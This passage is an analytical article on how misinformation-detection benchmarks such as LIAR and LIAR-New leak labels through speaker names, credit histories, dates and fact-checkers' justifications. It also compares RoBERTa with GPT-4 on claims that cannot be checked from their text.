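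| MM-COVID | 77.1 | 51.2 | fails |
| TruthSeeker2023 | 66.8 | 50.0 | fails |
| Twitter16 | 66.4 | 43.3 | fails |
| Twitter15 | 62.2 | 48.9 | fails |
| CoAID | 60.9 | 50.2 | fails |
| LIAR-New | 48.1 | 50.0 | passes |
| LIAR | 39.5 | 49.3 | passes |

In TruthSeeker2023, some politicians' names strongly predict the label. The dataset's developers used keywords from about 1,400 PolitiFact claims to collect some 180,000 tweets, then labelled the tweets according to the original claims. One false claim about a politician could thus produce thousands of "false" tweets with the same name in them. Only 44 of the 10,664 tweets that mention Biden are labelled "true", and all 2,584 that mention Harris are labelled "false". Of the tweets that mention Trump, 63 percent are labelled "true".

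None of LIAR's 40 most frequent words is as lopsided as these, but its pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forest probably gave nearly every claim the same label. The forest scored ten points below random guessing, which is odd for a trained model. In Thibault and colleagues' version of LIAR, 65.2 percent of the claims that remain after removing the mixed ones are true. A program that always answers "true" would have an F1 of 2 × 0.652 / (0.652 + 1) = 0.789 for true claims and 0 for false ones, which averages to 39.5 percent, the reported figure. With three labels, the same program would score 22.9 percent, which also matches the reported figure. The scores for three other datasets that pass, FEVER, FEVEROUS and COVID-Fact, also match those of a program that always gives the same answer.

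The forest can predict "true" even when a claim's words help predict its label. Suppose that 35 percent of all claims are false but 45 percent of those that mention Obama are. "True" is still the more likely label whether or not a claim mentions him, so the forest would always predict it and the association would not affect the score. A measure based on probabilities instead of final labels would detect the association.

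Thibault and colleagues intended to count mostly false claims as false, but they must have grouped LIAR's "barely-true" claims with the true ones. Otherwise, their share of true claims could not have been 52 percent before mixed claims were removed. By PolitiFact's definition, "barely-true" claims belong with the false ones.

Even a valid pass on this test would leave many possible cues untested. The 40 most frequent words exclude nearly all politicians' names, and a name that occurs in only 15 claims can still reliably predict their labels. The forest could combine the 40 words only with one another. An encoder can also group claims that share no words, such as paraphrases of one talking point. The SVM's results already show that LIAR's full vocabulary predicts labels, whether or not the 40 most common words do.

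### Why nobody has audited LIAR's dates

If a dataset's false claims come mostly from one period, anything that reveals the period becomes a cue. Thibault and colleagues tested for this with another random forest, trained only on each claim's date, counted in days from the first claim in the dataset. For tweets, they used the first three digits of the tweet's ID, which encode its posting time. The forest reached a macro F1 of 95.9 percent on Twitter16 and 85.6 percent on Twitter15, so a tweet's posting time nearly determined its label in those datasets. On LIAR-New, it reached 53.7 percent, close to chance.

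The test could not include LIAR because the dataset has no date field. *Sentimental LIAR* (2020) lists all 14 of its fields. LIAR-New's result is a poor substitute, since that dataset covers little more than a year, while LIAR covers about ten. The mix of ratings can change a lot over longer periods. In LIAR-New, 73 percent of the claims have one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 28 percent in LIAR. A model could roughly infer the year of a claim from words such as "stimulus" or "Common Core".

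Researchers may be able to use LIAR's identifiers as rough substitutes for the missing dates, just as Thibault and colleagues used tweet numbers, if the identifiers follow PolitiFact's numbering. PolitiFact numbers its fact-checks roughly in order. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* collected LIAR-New by taking numbers 21300 to 23300, which run from September 2021 to November 2022. LIAR's identifiers look like earlier numbers in the same series. For example, an entry on the Bush tax cuts has number 603, and one on Trump's business record has 12009.

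### Removing and swapping names

An association in the data is a problem only if the model uses it. Murayama and colleagues tested whether BERT uses names by training it on MultiFC claims with and without them. With the full text, BERT labelled 68.1 percent of the test claims correctly. Accuracy fell to 65.6 percent when they deleted all names of people, places and organisations from both training and test claims, but only to 67.5 percent when they replaced each person's name with the office held at the time, such as President of the United States.

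Always answering "false" would have scored about 52 percent, so BERT kept roughly 14 of its 16.5 points above that baseline without names. The losses are close to the margin of error, which is about 2.3 points for a test set of this size. Names therefore seem to account for a small part of BERT's accuracy. But retraining may hide some of the original model's reliance on names, because a model that can't use "Obama" can learn to use "health care law" instead. The researchers would have to remove names only at test time to measure that reliance.

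The same names did harm on later claims. After training on claims from 2012 to 2015, BERT scored 63.9 percent on claims from 2016 to 2018 with the full text and 65.9 percent with all names deleted. Replacing people with their offices and deleting the other names gave 67.1 percent, a gain of about 76 claims out of 2,389. A cue that helps slightly within one period and hurts in the next behaves as a shortcut should. Part of the gain may have another source, however, since the offices gave the model up-to-date information that the names did not. (Researchers have since developed training methods against reliance on names, among them Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*.)

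Flores and Hao ran the closest test on LIAR itself. They selected true statements that mention a Republican or Democratic politician and would become untrue with a different name, and replaced each Democrat with a random Republican and vice versa. A model that checked the statements against facts should have changed its answer to "false" almost every time. BERT changed its label for 20.0 percent of the statements, and the average probability of "false" rose by 0.052. Negating statements with a script, for instance by turning "is" into "is not", changed 15.5 percent of the labels.

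This is fairly good evidence that Flores and Hao's BERT did not check facts about politicians, but much weaker evidence that it used names as shortcuts, since four labels in five stayed the same. They also had no control group of swaps that leave the truth unchanged, so we don't know whether the other 20 percent of labels changed because of the facts, the new person, the new party or just a different word. Their model was also poor, with a binary accuracy of 57.5 percent, about one point above the majority baseline. An encoder that reaches 65 percent has learned more from LIAR and might respond to names differently.

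### Can word attributions find the cues?

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a model's answer. Flores and Hao applied one to a BERT model trained on news articles from the 2016 election, not to their LIAR model. The words with the most extreme scores occurred in few articles, and some were names that appeared only once or twice, such as Sanford and Gore. Trump, Hillary and Obama each had an average score close to zero. If LIAR models behave similarly, an audit of frequent words would miss the words with the most extreme scores.

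Attributions can miss name cues, though. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022), in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, tested the popular attribution method SHAP on a logistic regression, whose word weights can be read directly. The model had learned to recognise news outlets, and names such as Breitbart and CNN were among its 50 largest weights. SHAP's top 50 included only one outlet, the Russian agency TASS, which was 30th by SHAP score but third by weight. The rankings differ partly because the researchers averaged SHAP's scores over all articles, which favours common words, whereas a rare word can have a large weight. Someone who looked only at the averaged scores would still have overlooked the cue.

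Highlighted phrases can also mislead when claims are short. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* observes that on LIAR, the phrases such methods highlight already read like a plausible explanation. In an 18-word claim, almost any highlighted phrase will look relevant, whether or not the model used it sensibly.

### Does the name call up a fact?

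A model that responds to a name is not necessarily taking a shortcut. Encoders are pretrained on a lot of text about American politicians, so "Romney" may activate stored facts about his career that bear on the claim. Deleting the name would remove the cue for those facts along with any shortcut, so accuracy could fall in either case.

Swaps can separate them if researchers independently control whether the claim is true and how often the name occurs with each label in the training data. In MultiFC, for example, the names Romney and McCain are associated with "true" to about the same degree, while Obama is associated with "false".

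| Claim | Swap | Truth | Name's association | Model using facts | Model using the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… was governor of Massachusetts" | Romney to McCain | changes to false | about the same | changes its answer | keeps its answer |
| "… won his party's nomination for president" | Romney to Obama | stays true | changes to false | keeps its answer | moves towards "false" |

Flores and Hao ran a version of the test in the first row, without matching the names' associations, but did not run the test in the second row. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023) used a similar design for summarization, replacing one politician with another in news articles and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The summaries differed consistently, which shows that language models can treat two names differently in identical contexts, but a summary has no truth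 label to compare the change with.

On LIAR, the test would need several hundred pairs of original and swapped claims, with word associations counted in LIAR's training set. It would also need negated versions, such as "was never governor of Massachusetts", since a model could label the original true just because "Romney" and "Massachusetts" often occur together. The main work would be fact-checking every swapped claim, because PolitiFact's verdicts cover only the originals.

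## Do the speaker's record and the fact-checker's explanation give away the label?

Encoders that see only the claim pick the correct rating out of LIAR's six 26 to 28 percent of the time. Models that also see the speaker's credit history have reached 41 to 46 percent, and adding the fact-checker's explanation raises scores too. Some of this gain is probably label leakage, which means the input contains information that someone produced from the label and that would not exist yet for a new claim.

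### How the credit history contains the label

Wang illustrates the credit history with Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate in 2012, whose record is {19, 32, 34, 58, 33}. PolitiFact had rated 19 of his statements Pants on Fire, 32 false, 34 barely-true, 58 half-true and 33 mostly-true. There is no count for "true", and because the numbers include the statement being judged, Wang advises researchers to subtract its label first. The documentation by Alhindi and colleagues likewise describes the counts as totals "including the current statement". (*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* describes them as counts from the training set only, which would make the test claims safe, but that doesn't fit either of the other descriptions.)

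Counting the current claim in the speaker's record hardly matters for Romney. The same five numbers accompany all of his claims, so they cannot distinguish the false ones from the rest. The record gives away the most when it is short. If PolitiFact has rated a speaker only once, the record contains either a single 1, in the column of the correct label, or five zeros, which mean the label is "true". A model that learns this rule will label all such claims correctly without using their text.

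A speaker's record still reveals a lot when it covers two ratings. Suppose the two ratings are independent and each of the six possible ratings is equally likely. A model could always answer with a rating that appears in the record, or with "true" if all the counts are zero. It would be right whenever the two ratings agree, which is one case in six, and half the time when they differ. Its accuracy would be 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2 ≈ 58 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

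Speakers with one or two ratings are probably common in LIAR. *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles* (Long, Lu and colleagues, 2017) reports 3,341 speakers for the 12,836 statements, and *A Decision-Based Heterogenous Graph Attention Network for Multi-Class Fake News Detection* (2025) reports 3,318. Either count gives an average of fewer than four statements per speaker, even though PolitiFact has rated some politicians hundreds of times.

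### Why subtracting the label does not help

Suppose that a researcher follows Wang's advice. These are the records that would then accompany Romney's claims:

| Rating of the claim | Pants on Fire | False | Barely-true | Half-true | Mostly-true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | **18** | 32 | 34 | 58 | 33 |
| False | 19 | **31** | 34 | 58 | 33 |
| Barely-true | 19 | 32 | **33** | 58 | 33 |
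| Half-true | 19 | 32 | 34 | **57** | 33 |
| Mostly-true | 19 | 32 | 34 | 58 | **32** |
| True | 19 | 32 | 34 | 58 | 33 |

Subtracting each claim's own rating from the speaker's record helps with speakers who have only one rated claim, whose records now contain only zeros, but it creates a new leak for everyone with a longer record. A model can work out Romney's full record from any two of his claims in the training data that have different ratings, because the larger number in each column is the full count. It can then compare the full record with the one given for a particular claim. Whichever number is one lower identifies the claim's rating, and if none is lower, the claim is rated true. Before the subtraction, all of Romney's claims had the same record, so a model could not use it to tell their ratings apart.

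The correction also requires the correct label of every test claim. A new claim has no label to subtract, so a model would receive Romney's full record. In the corrected training data, his full record appears only with true claims. A model that had learned this pattern would therefore label every new claim by Romney as true.

A decision tree can easily learn this pattern by separating 57 from 58 for one particular speaker, but a neural network that receives the counts alongside hundreds of other numbers might not pick up such a small difference. A researcher who reports a high score after subtracting the labels would still have to show that the model didn't use the pattern.

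Machine-learning researchers know this problem from target encoding, which replaces a category, such as the speaker, with a statistic about the labels in that category. *CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017), a paper about a decision-tree library, analyses several ways of calculating the statistic. The simplest is to average the labels of all training examples in the category, including the example being encoded. If every category has only one example, the average is that example's label, and a model can fit the training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data.

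Leaving out the example's own label seems to be the obvious remedy, but Prokhorenkova and colleagues show that it "does not prevent target leakage". Their counterexample is a dataset with only one category. Let *n* be the number of examples, *n*⁺ the number with label 1, and *y* the label of the current example, either 1 or 0. Without a smoothing term that they add, the leave-one-out average is

(*n*⁺ − *y*) / (*n* − 1).

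If a speaker has made 100 claims, 60 of them true, and each claim is left out of its own speaker record, the share of true claims in that record is 59/99 for a true claim and 60/99 for a false one. A single threshold between the two values separates all the true claims from all the false ones. Romney's table shows the same pattern with six labels.

Their setup differs in that test examples get the full average, because the test labels are supposed to be unknown. The leak then harms the model, which has learned a rule that no longer works. If a researcher also subtracts the labels of LIAR's test claims, the rule still works and the leak raises the test score.

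Leakage from target encoding is often modest. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that calculating the encoding from all the data, including the test rows, raised the AUC by an average of 0.021 across 1,208 datasets. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) The leakage may well be worse than average in LIAR because so many of its speakers have few statements. *Quantile Encoder* (2021) describes categories with only one or a few examples as the main weakness of target encoding.

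### What a clean record would contain

LIAR's credit histories include ratings from years after the speaker made the claim, whereas a clean history would count only those PolitiFact had already published. The sample row in *Sentimental LIAR* is a claim that John McCain opposed a rule requiring the government to buy American-made motorcycles. The row lists the speaker as a Democratic President from Illinois, evidently Barack Obama. His counts are 70 barely-true, 71 false, 160 half-true, 163 mostly-true and 9 Pants on Fire, 473 in total.

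McCain was Obama's opponent in the 2008 election, when PolitiFact was about a year old and Obama was not yet president, so most of those 473 ratings must have come later. In *Dataset Truthfulness Counts*, a discussion on the dataset's Hugging Face page, thecoder5311 asked about the 160 and 163 next to a different claim from the same election, that Hillary Clinton had agreed with McCain on Iran. Obama's final totals therefore seem to appear with his claims whatever their date. Subtracting one label from those totals would leave hundreds of later ratings in place.

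Prokhorenkova and colleagues solve the problem by putting the training examples in a random order and calculating each example's statistic only from the examples before it. For test examples, the statistic can be calculated from the whole training set. For LIAR, the real order of the fact-checks would be better than a random one. The dataset has no dates, but its identifiers seem to follow PolitiFact's numbering, so researchers could sort the statements by identifier and count each speaker's earlier ratings, including "true" ratings. The counts would be incomplete because LIAR does not contain every fact-check, and many speakers would have no record at all, but a classifier would face the same situation with a new claim.

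### What credit history did to the scores

Adding the credit history lowered the accuracy of Wang's neural network on the six ratings from 27.0 to 24.1 percent. He does not say whether he subtracted the labels in this experiment, though his advice suggests that he did. His network may also have been poorly suited to counts, because it represented the metadata with vectors that started out random.

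Long and colleagues got a very different result in the same year. Their model was an LSTM, and one version also used attention, which weights words differently depending on the speaker and topic. Party, location and job title together raised the attention version's accuracy from 25.5 to 27.9 percent, and adding the credit history raised it to 41.5 percent. They do not mention subtracting the current statement's label from the credit history. In the text, they give the improvement from credit history as 3 percent, but their results show 12 to 13 points when it is the only profile field.

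Kirilin and Strube (2018), in *Speaker2Credit*, collected a larger set of records from PolitiFact, with a sixth count for "true". Oshikawa, Qian and Wang (2018), in *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection*, report that replacing LIAR's credit history with these records raised an LSTM's accuracy from 41.5 to 45.7 percent, and that the model gave the speaker's record more attention than the claim itself. Researchers look up a record by the speaker's name, job, party and state, so all claims with the same details get the same record. The documentation does not describe correcting the counts for the claim being judged. Adding a count for "true" makes the record more informative about the speaker, but without that correction it also makes the leak more complete.

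| Model | Labels | Without credit history | With credit history | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, CNN | 6 | 27.0% | 24.1% | recommended, not confirmed |
| Long and colleagues, LSTM | 6 | 24.5% | 36.8% | none mentioned |
| Long and colleagues, LSTM with attention | 6 | 25.5% | 38.5% | none mentioned |
| The same, with party, location and job | 6 | 27.9% | 41.5% | none mentioned |
| Kirilin and Strube, LSTM with all metadata | 6 | not reported | 45.7% | none described |
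| *Sentimental LIAR*, BERT and CNN with emotion scores | 2 | 65.5% | 70.0% | none described |

The gain in the last row is hard to interpret. *Sentimental LIAR* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2020) counts half-true claims as false, which makes "false" the majority label. The same network reached 68.8 percent without emotion scores or credit history, so the credit history may only have made up for accuracy lost by adding the emotion scores. When BERT was given the credit-history counts and emotion scores along with the claim, accuracy was 67.2 percent and macro F1 was 0.40, which is what a model that always gives the same label would get. The best result is therefore only about three points above the majority baseline. The paper describes its 70 percent accuracy as a 30 percent improvement on earlier results for LIAR, but those results were for six labels.

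Later encoder models also use the credit history. *X-CapsNet For Fake News Detection* (Goldani, Safabakhsh and Momtazi, 2023) combines BERT or RoBERTa with features such as the number of words, a sentiment score and the speaker's history. It describes these features without mentioning a correction either.

Honest use of a speaker's reputation may not explain all of the large gains. Romney's most common rating, half-true, accounts for 58 of his 176 counted statements. A model that always answered "half-true" for him would be right 33 percent of the time, or less once his true statements are included, since the counts omit them. The equivalent figure for Obama is 34 percent. For Rick Perry, the former governor of Texas, it is 29 percent, based on the sample record in Oshikawa and colleagues. To average 41.5 percent over all speakers, a model must either gain a lot from the text, which claim-only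 models do not, or do much better on less prominent speakers. Some of those speakers may have lopsided records, but they are also the ones for whom the uncorrected counts reveal the most about the label.

This makes leakage a likely explanation for part of the gain, but does not show how large that part is. A direct test would train one model on the published counts alone and another on counts that include only ratings made before the claim's own. The difference in accuracy would show how much the model gains from the claim's own rating and later ones.

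Removing the credit history would be less informative if the model still had the speaker's name. The model can learn from the training labels how PolitiFact usually rates that person, which partly replaces the credit history. In *Discovering Differential Features* (2019), removing the speaker from a LIAR model's input lowered accuracy more than removing the credit history or any other profile field.

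### Is a speaker's record fair evidence?

Even if a speaker's credit history did not leak the label, researchers disagree about whether a truthfulness classifier should use it. Long and colleagues argue that whether speakers tell the truth depends largely on their profile, especially their credit history. This is plausible up to a point, since people who have often been wrong are more likely to be wrong again, and a careful reader would consider that before checking a claim. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that a credit history will often be unavailable in practice, so they report results without it.

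*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* leaves out all metadata, mainly because PolitiFact does not choose statements at random. A politician may make a few controversial false claims that PolitiFact checks and many unremarkable true ones that it ignores.

In an invented example, Speaker A makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. Fact-checkers examine 40 of the false claims and only 20 of the true ones, so two-thirds of A's checked claims are false, compared with 5% of all A's claims. Speaker B is wrong four times as often as A but talks mostly about budget figures, which fact-checkers examine even when they seem right.

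| | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False claims | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| False claims checked | 40 | 40 |
| True claims checked | 20 | 60 |
| Share of false claims in the record | 67% | 40% |

Speaker A's record shows 67 percent false claims when the real figure is 5 percent, and it looks worse than the record of speaker B, who is less reliable. The distortion depends on how much more likely fact-checkers are to examine a false claim than a true one. For speaker A, the probabilities are 40/50 and 20/950, a ratio of 38. Multiplying the real odds of a false claim by this ratio gives the odds in the record:

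50/950 × 38 = 2, or two false claims for every true one.

Whether the record is good evidence therefore depends on where the next claim comes from. If fact-checkers selected it in the same way as before, the right starting estimate of the chance that speaker A's claim is false is 67 percent. LIAR's test claims were selected this way, so a clean record could legitimately raise a model's score on them. If the claim is just the next thing speaker A says, the right estimate is 5 percent, and a classifier that called all of this speaker's claims false would be wrong 95 percent of the time. A credit history is thus a shortcut for any tool meant to judge claims that no fact-checker has selected.

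The record also cannot show which of a speaker's claims are false. Romney's counts are the same for his most accurate statement and his least accurate one, so only the text or outside evidence can separate them. Some entries don't name an individual speaker. One example in Wang's paper, a false story about food stamps, lists the speaker as "Facebook posts", so its credit history combines the ratings of unrelated people.

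Oshikawa and colleagues also raise a fairness objection, citing a warning by the computer scientist Andreas Vlachos that relying too much on who is speaking could silence minorities. They also consider it dangerous to trust a publisher just because it has no recorded mistakes, since most publishers of fake news in one collection had published only one fake item. Newly created accounts would benefit from the same error because they have no record yet.

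### LIAR-PLUS and the fact-checker's explanation

PolitiFact's articles contain much better evidence than a list of past ratings. LIAR-PLUS, the extended dataset by Alhindi and colleagues, adds a passage from the article to every statement. They call this passage the justification and extracted it automatically:

1. If the article has a section called "Our Ruling", take all the sentences in it. Otherwise, take the last five sentences of the article.
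2. Delete every sentence that contains the verdict or a word from a list of forbidden, verdict-related words.

The second step is necessary because the articles usually end by stating the rating. The article about Donald Trump's GDP claim, for example, ends with "We rate his claim Pants on Fire!" After publishing their paper, Alhindi and colleagues found that their list missed a few words, so some verdicts remained in the text. They extended the list and released a second version of the dataset in October 2018. Results on LIAR-PLUS therefore depend on which version a study used.

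*Where is your Evidence?* (2018), a poster, compares models that receive only the statement with models that also receive the justification. The models were logistic regression, a support vector machine and two kinds of LSTM. Adding the justification improved all of them, with two labels and with six. Still, no score on the poster's charts is above 0.45 for six labels or 0.70 for two.

Pretrained encoders did not do dramatically better, judging by Chernyavskiy and Ilvovsky's six-way macro F1 of 0.40 to 0.41. Oshikawa and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Karimi and others, who added PolitiFact's full reports to LIAR and raised six-way accuracy by about 4 points.

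These scores are low for models that have a professional's reasoning in front of them, and a person reading the justification would often be able to name the rating. The poster has several examples:

- A claim that the United States has the highest tax rate in the world is false. The justification states that all the data PolitiFact examined "prove him wrong".
- A claim that Trump had given more money to Democratic candidates than to Republicans is mostly false. According to the justification, it "contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts". This is nearly identical to PolitiFact's definition of the rating.
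- A claim that a provision of Obama's health care law allows forced home inspections is Pants on Fire. The justification calls what bloggers had described "an egregious abuse of the law".

A list of forbidden words can remove "false" and "Pants on Fire", but it will not reliably catch a paraphrase of a rating's definition. A longer list would have a limited effect, because the writer already had a rating in mind when choosing the facts, their order and the tone. In another LIAR-PLUS example, about a claim on education cuts in Florida that was rated half-true, the passage repeats the claim, then continues with "However" and describes an exaggeration. A model could learn that "however" often accompanies the middle ratings without understanding Florida's budget.

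The justifications do contain evidence. For a claim that Canada had created more jobs than the United States in January, the justification gives job figures for both countries in earlier months and a comparison adjusted for population. A model that combined these numbers correctly would be doing part of a fact-checker's work. LIAR-PLUS is thus a reasonable test of whether a model can turn a finished argument into a rating, but a poor test of whether it can judge a new claim, for which nobody has found the figures, decided which ones matter or written the argument. The same objection applies to tests that give GPT-4 the PolitiFact article or allow a web search that returns it.

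Newer datasets still include the explanations. LIAR2, Xu and Kechadi's successor to LIAR, has about 23,000 statements. According to Papers with Code, its explanations average 94.4 tokens and its statements 17.7, so a model given both gets more than five times as much text from the fact-checker as from the speaker.

Alternatively, a language model can write the explanation. Kumar, Mazumder and colleagues (2025) train encoders on such explanations in *Improving the fact-checking performance of language models*. Their approach relies on language models' ability to recognise whether one text supports or contradicts another. Such explanations could also exist for a new claim, but only if the language model writes them without access to the verdict and from evidence that predates the fact-check.

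## Can a classifier label claims that nobody could check?

Nobody can rate the claim "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator is meant. A model that judges truth should therefore do worse on such claims than on claims with all the necessary details. If it does equally well on both, it must be using something other than the facts. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* used this idea to compare RoBERTa with GPT-4. RoBERTa did best on the claims that annotators had considered impossible to check.

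### How annotators decided what can be checked

The test used LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 PolitiFact claims from late 2021 and 2022. Three annotators gave each claim one of three Possibility labels, based on whether its text gives enough context to assess it.

| Label | Claims | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 927 | Clear as it stands, or the missing context hardly matters | "The earth is flat" |
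| Hard | 581 | Important context is missing, but someone might work it out | "Senator X is against the $15 million cut" |
| Impossible | 449 | Nobody could recover the missing context, or there is no claim at all | "The senator said the earth is flat" |

Annotators found it hard to agree on which claims could be checked. In a first attempt with only two labels, Possible and Impossible, two annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 claims (Cohen's kappa of 0.31). The team then added the Hard label and a third annotator, and relabelled everything. Even so, 342 claims received Possible from one annotator and Impossible from another. The team reviewed these again, discussing many of them one by one. Labelling errors would make the three groups more alike, so they probably hide some of the differences between them.

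### RoBERTa and GPT-4 on the three groups

The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on LIAR, once with all six ratings and once with two. For the test, they merged the six-way model's answers into true and false. GPT-4 received no training on LIAR. One prompt asked it for a true-or-false answer, and another for a score from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 counting as true. These are the macro F1 scores, in percent:

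| Model | Possible | Hard | Impossible | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, true or false | 73.7 | 68.8 | 58.5 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4, score | 61.5 | 61.1 | 49.9 | 60.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, six ratings | 57.3 | 60.9 | 71.5 | 64.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, two ratings | 55.3 | 58.2 | 66.1 | 60.3 |

GPT-4 did worst on claims that lacked context, as expected of a model that judges truth, while RoBERTa did best on them. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* suggests that RoBERTa may rely on patterns in the distribution of claims and labels, which it can use without the missing context. Memorized verdicts from LIAR are unlikely to explain this result, because most of LIAR's claims are at least five years older than LIAR-New's.

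### How much could the balance of labels explain?

About 85 percent of the claims in LIAR-New have one of the three lower ratings, according to *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection* (Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues, 2024). A program that labels every claim "false" would therefore be more accurate than any of the four models, the best of which reached 81.2 percent. That program's macro F1 would be only about 46 percent, so macro F1 is the better measure here. But macro F1 also depends on the share of true claims, which may differ between the three groups.

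The paper does not report that share for each group, but the published scores limit what it can be. Let *a* be the number of true claims that a model labels correctly, *b* the number of false claims it labels correctly, and *e* its number of errors. Then

macro F1 = *a* / (2*a* + *e*) + *b* / (2*b* + *e*).

Accuracy gives *e* and the sum of *a* and *b*, so the two scores together determine *a* and *b*. (The equation doesn't determine which number belongs to the false claims, but it must be the larger one because so many claims are false.) The number of true claims in a group is then between *a* and *a* + *e*. Combining the limits from all four models with the overall share of 15 percent gives the last column below. The other columns show approximate results for GPT-4 with the true-or-false prompt and RoBERTa trained on six ratings.

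| Group | GPT-4: true claims right | GPT-4: false claims right | RoBERTa: true claims right | RoBERTa: false claims right | Share of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 46 | 798 | 35 | 701 | 5–14% |
| Hard | 96 | 334 | 105 | 266 | 19–34% |
| Impossible | 36 | 283 | 41 | 334 | 11–26% |

The Impossible group probably has a larger share of true claims than the Possible group, and this alone would raise RoBERTa's macro F1 on the Impossible group. Suppose RoBERTa correctly labels 41 percent of true claims and 83 percent of false ones in both groups. If 9 percent of the Possible claims and 17 percent of the Impossible claims are true, its macro F1 is 57 percent on the Possible group and 61 percent on the Impossible group, even though it is no better at telling true from false in the second group.

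The actual rise was 14 points. Label balance could account for all of it only if the six-way RoBERTa never called a false Impossible claim true and the two-way RoBERTa recognised every true claim in the Possible group. Neither is likely for models this weak. Still, some unknown part of RoBERTa's rise comes from the labels, so the rise is not good evidence on its own.

The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because within each group they labelled the same claims. GPT-4 scores 16 points higher than RoBERTa on the Possible claims and 13 points lower on the Impossible ones. The order also reverses for the other three pairings of a GPT-4 prompt with a RoBERTa model, so the reversal does not depend on one choice of prompt or training labels.

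RoBERTa's macro F1 on the Impossible claims was 71.5 percent. Always answering "false" would score below 48 percent, and random guessing would score no more than about 50. RoBERTa must therefore have used something in the text that is associated with PolitiFact's ratings. If the annotators were right that these claims cannot be checked from the text, RoBERTa was predicting the ratings without checking the claims.

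### What might RoBERTa have picked up?

Almost all of RoBERTa's lead on the Impossible claims comes from false ones. It labelled about 51 more false claims correctly than GPT-4 did, but only about 5 more true ones. GPT-4 labelled roughly 46 more of these claims true than RoBERTa did, so the gap partly reflects GPT-4's tendency to label claims true. GPT-4 also leaned towards "true" on LIAR, where the best threshold for separating true from false scores on the validation set was 71, not 50.

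GPT-4's explanations suggest one reason. The researchers read its reasoning for 100 claims they had marked Impossible in their first round of labelling. In some cases, GPT-4 seemed to treat an image or video mentioned in the claim as genuine. It gave a score of 70 out of 100 to a claim that images showed how climate change had destroyed the Greenland ice sheet and harmed a polar bear. PolitiFact rated this claim false because the two images were unrelated.

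References to images could help RoBERTa classify these claims. A claim such as "Image shows Donald Trump's new Christmas card" has probably circulated on social media, and fact-checkers tend to pick such posts because they look fabricated. A model that had learned to associate the words "image shows" with false claims would then do well without seeing any image. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it because Orlovskiy and colleagues have published labels for what is missing from each Hard or Impossible claim, including a category for evidence other than text. Comparing PolitiFact's ratings and RoBERTa's predictions across the categories would show whether claims in that category are mostly false and whether RoBERTa benefits from that.

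Some claims may also have been easier to check than their label suggests. One of the 100 claims was that there are 63 million abortions a year "in this country". GPT-4 assumed this meant the United States, recalled a figure of about 862,000 for 2017 and rejected the claim. That assumption is reasonable for PolitiFact, which mostly covers American politics, but it would be a poor one in a tool for readers elsewhere. RoBERTa may also have made some sensible guesses of this kind, but they seem unlikely to explain its lead, because GPT-4 has far more world knowledge and should have benefited more from them.

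### Does supplying the missing context help?

If GPT-4 did badly on these claims because it lacked context, it should improve when someone supplies it. Orlovskiy and colleagues tested this on the 1,030 Hard and Impossible claims. They found that the most important missing piece was nearly always one of five things: the speaker or another person, the place, the date, a text or subject that the claim left unspecified, or an image or recording. Their procedure had three steps:

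1. GPT-4 read the claim, chose the category of the missing information and asked a question about it, such as which country the claim referred to.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 played the user and answered from PolitiFact's article.
3. The first copy rated the claim again with the answer in view.

When GPT-4 had to choose between true and false, its macro F1 rose from 56.5 to 68.9 percent. Some of this gain may be leakage, because the simulated user who answered GPT-4's questions had read the fact-check. For example, when GPT-4 asked a more general question about a claim's source, the answer described the source as "a conspiracy theorist". Questions about a specific category reduced the leakage but may not have removed it.

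A useful counterpart test for RoBERTa would remove from Possible claims a detail that a fact-checker needs, for example by replacing a senator's name with "the senator". If the model's accuracy stayed the same, the detail would not have mattered to its answers. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, as it is whenever researchers delete names.

### Uncheckable claims and near-copies in LIAR

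The full LIAR dataset has no Possibility labels, but one of the researchers examined the 69 test entries that GPT-4 had declined to rate and agreed that nobody could assess them from the text. They include PolitiFact's headings and statements like "I said no to these big bank bailouts", which many politicians could have said.

That judgment seems a little generous to GPT-4. One of the entries is an accusation that Jill Chambers, identified as a Republican state legislator from Atlanta, personally profited from taxpayers' money. The accusation is vague, but a reporter would know where to start, so "Hard" would be a better label. The check also covered only the entries that GPT-4 refused, so it does not show how many uncheckable entries GPT-4 rated anyway.

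RoBERTa-large labelled 41 of the 69 entries correctly (59.4 percent), compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* takes this as a sign that RoBERTa may have learned a bias that won't generalise. But the margin of error is almost 12 points either way, and always answering "true" might have done nearly as well if these entries have the same mix of labels as the rest of the test set. The result is consistent with the one on LIAR-New but adds little evidence.

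RoBERTa's probabilities were less extreme on these entries, at an average distance of 0.23 from 0.5 (complete uncertainty), compared with 0.34 for the other test claims. A tool could use this difference to withhold some doubtful answers, although a distance of 0.23 still means a probability of about 73 percent for the chosen label.

The two models also make different mistakes on the claims that GPT-4 did score. GPT-4 was right and RoBERTa wrong on 241 of them, and the reverse was true of 174. The researchers represented every claim as a vector, so that similar claims would be close together, and measured the distance from each test claim to the nearest training claim. The average distance was 0.116 where only RoBERTa was right and 0.127 where only GPT-4 was right. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0005), and it suggests that RoBERTa gets some claims right because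 the training data contains similar ones.

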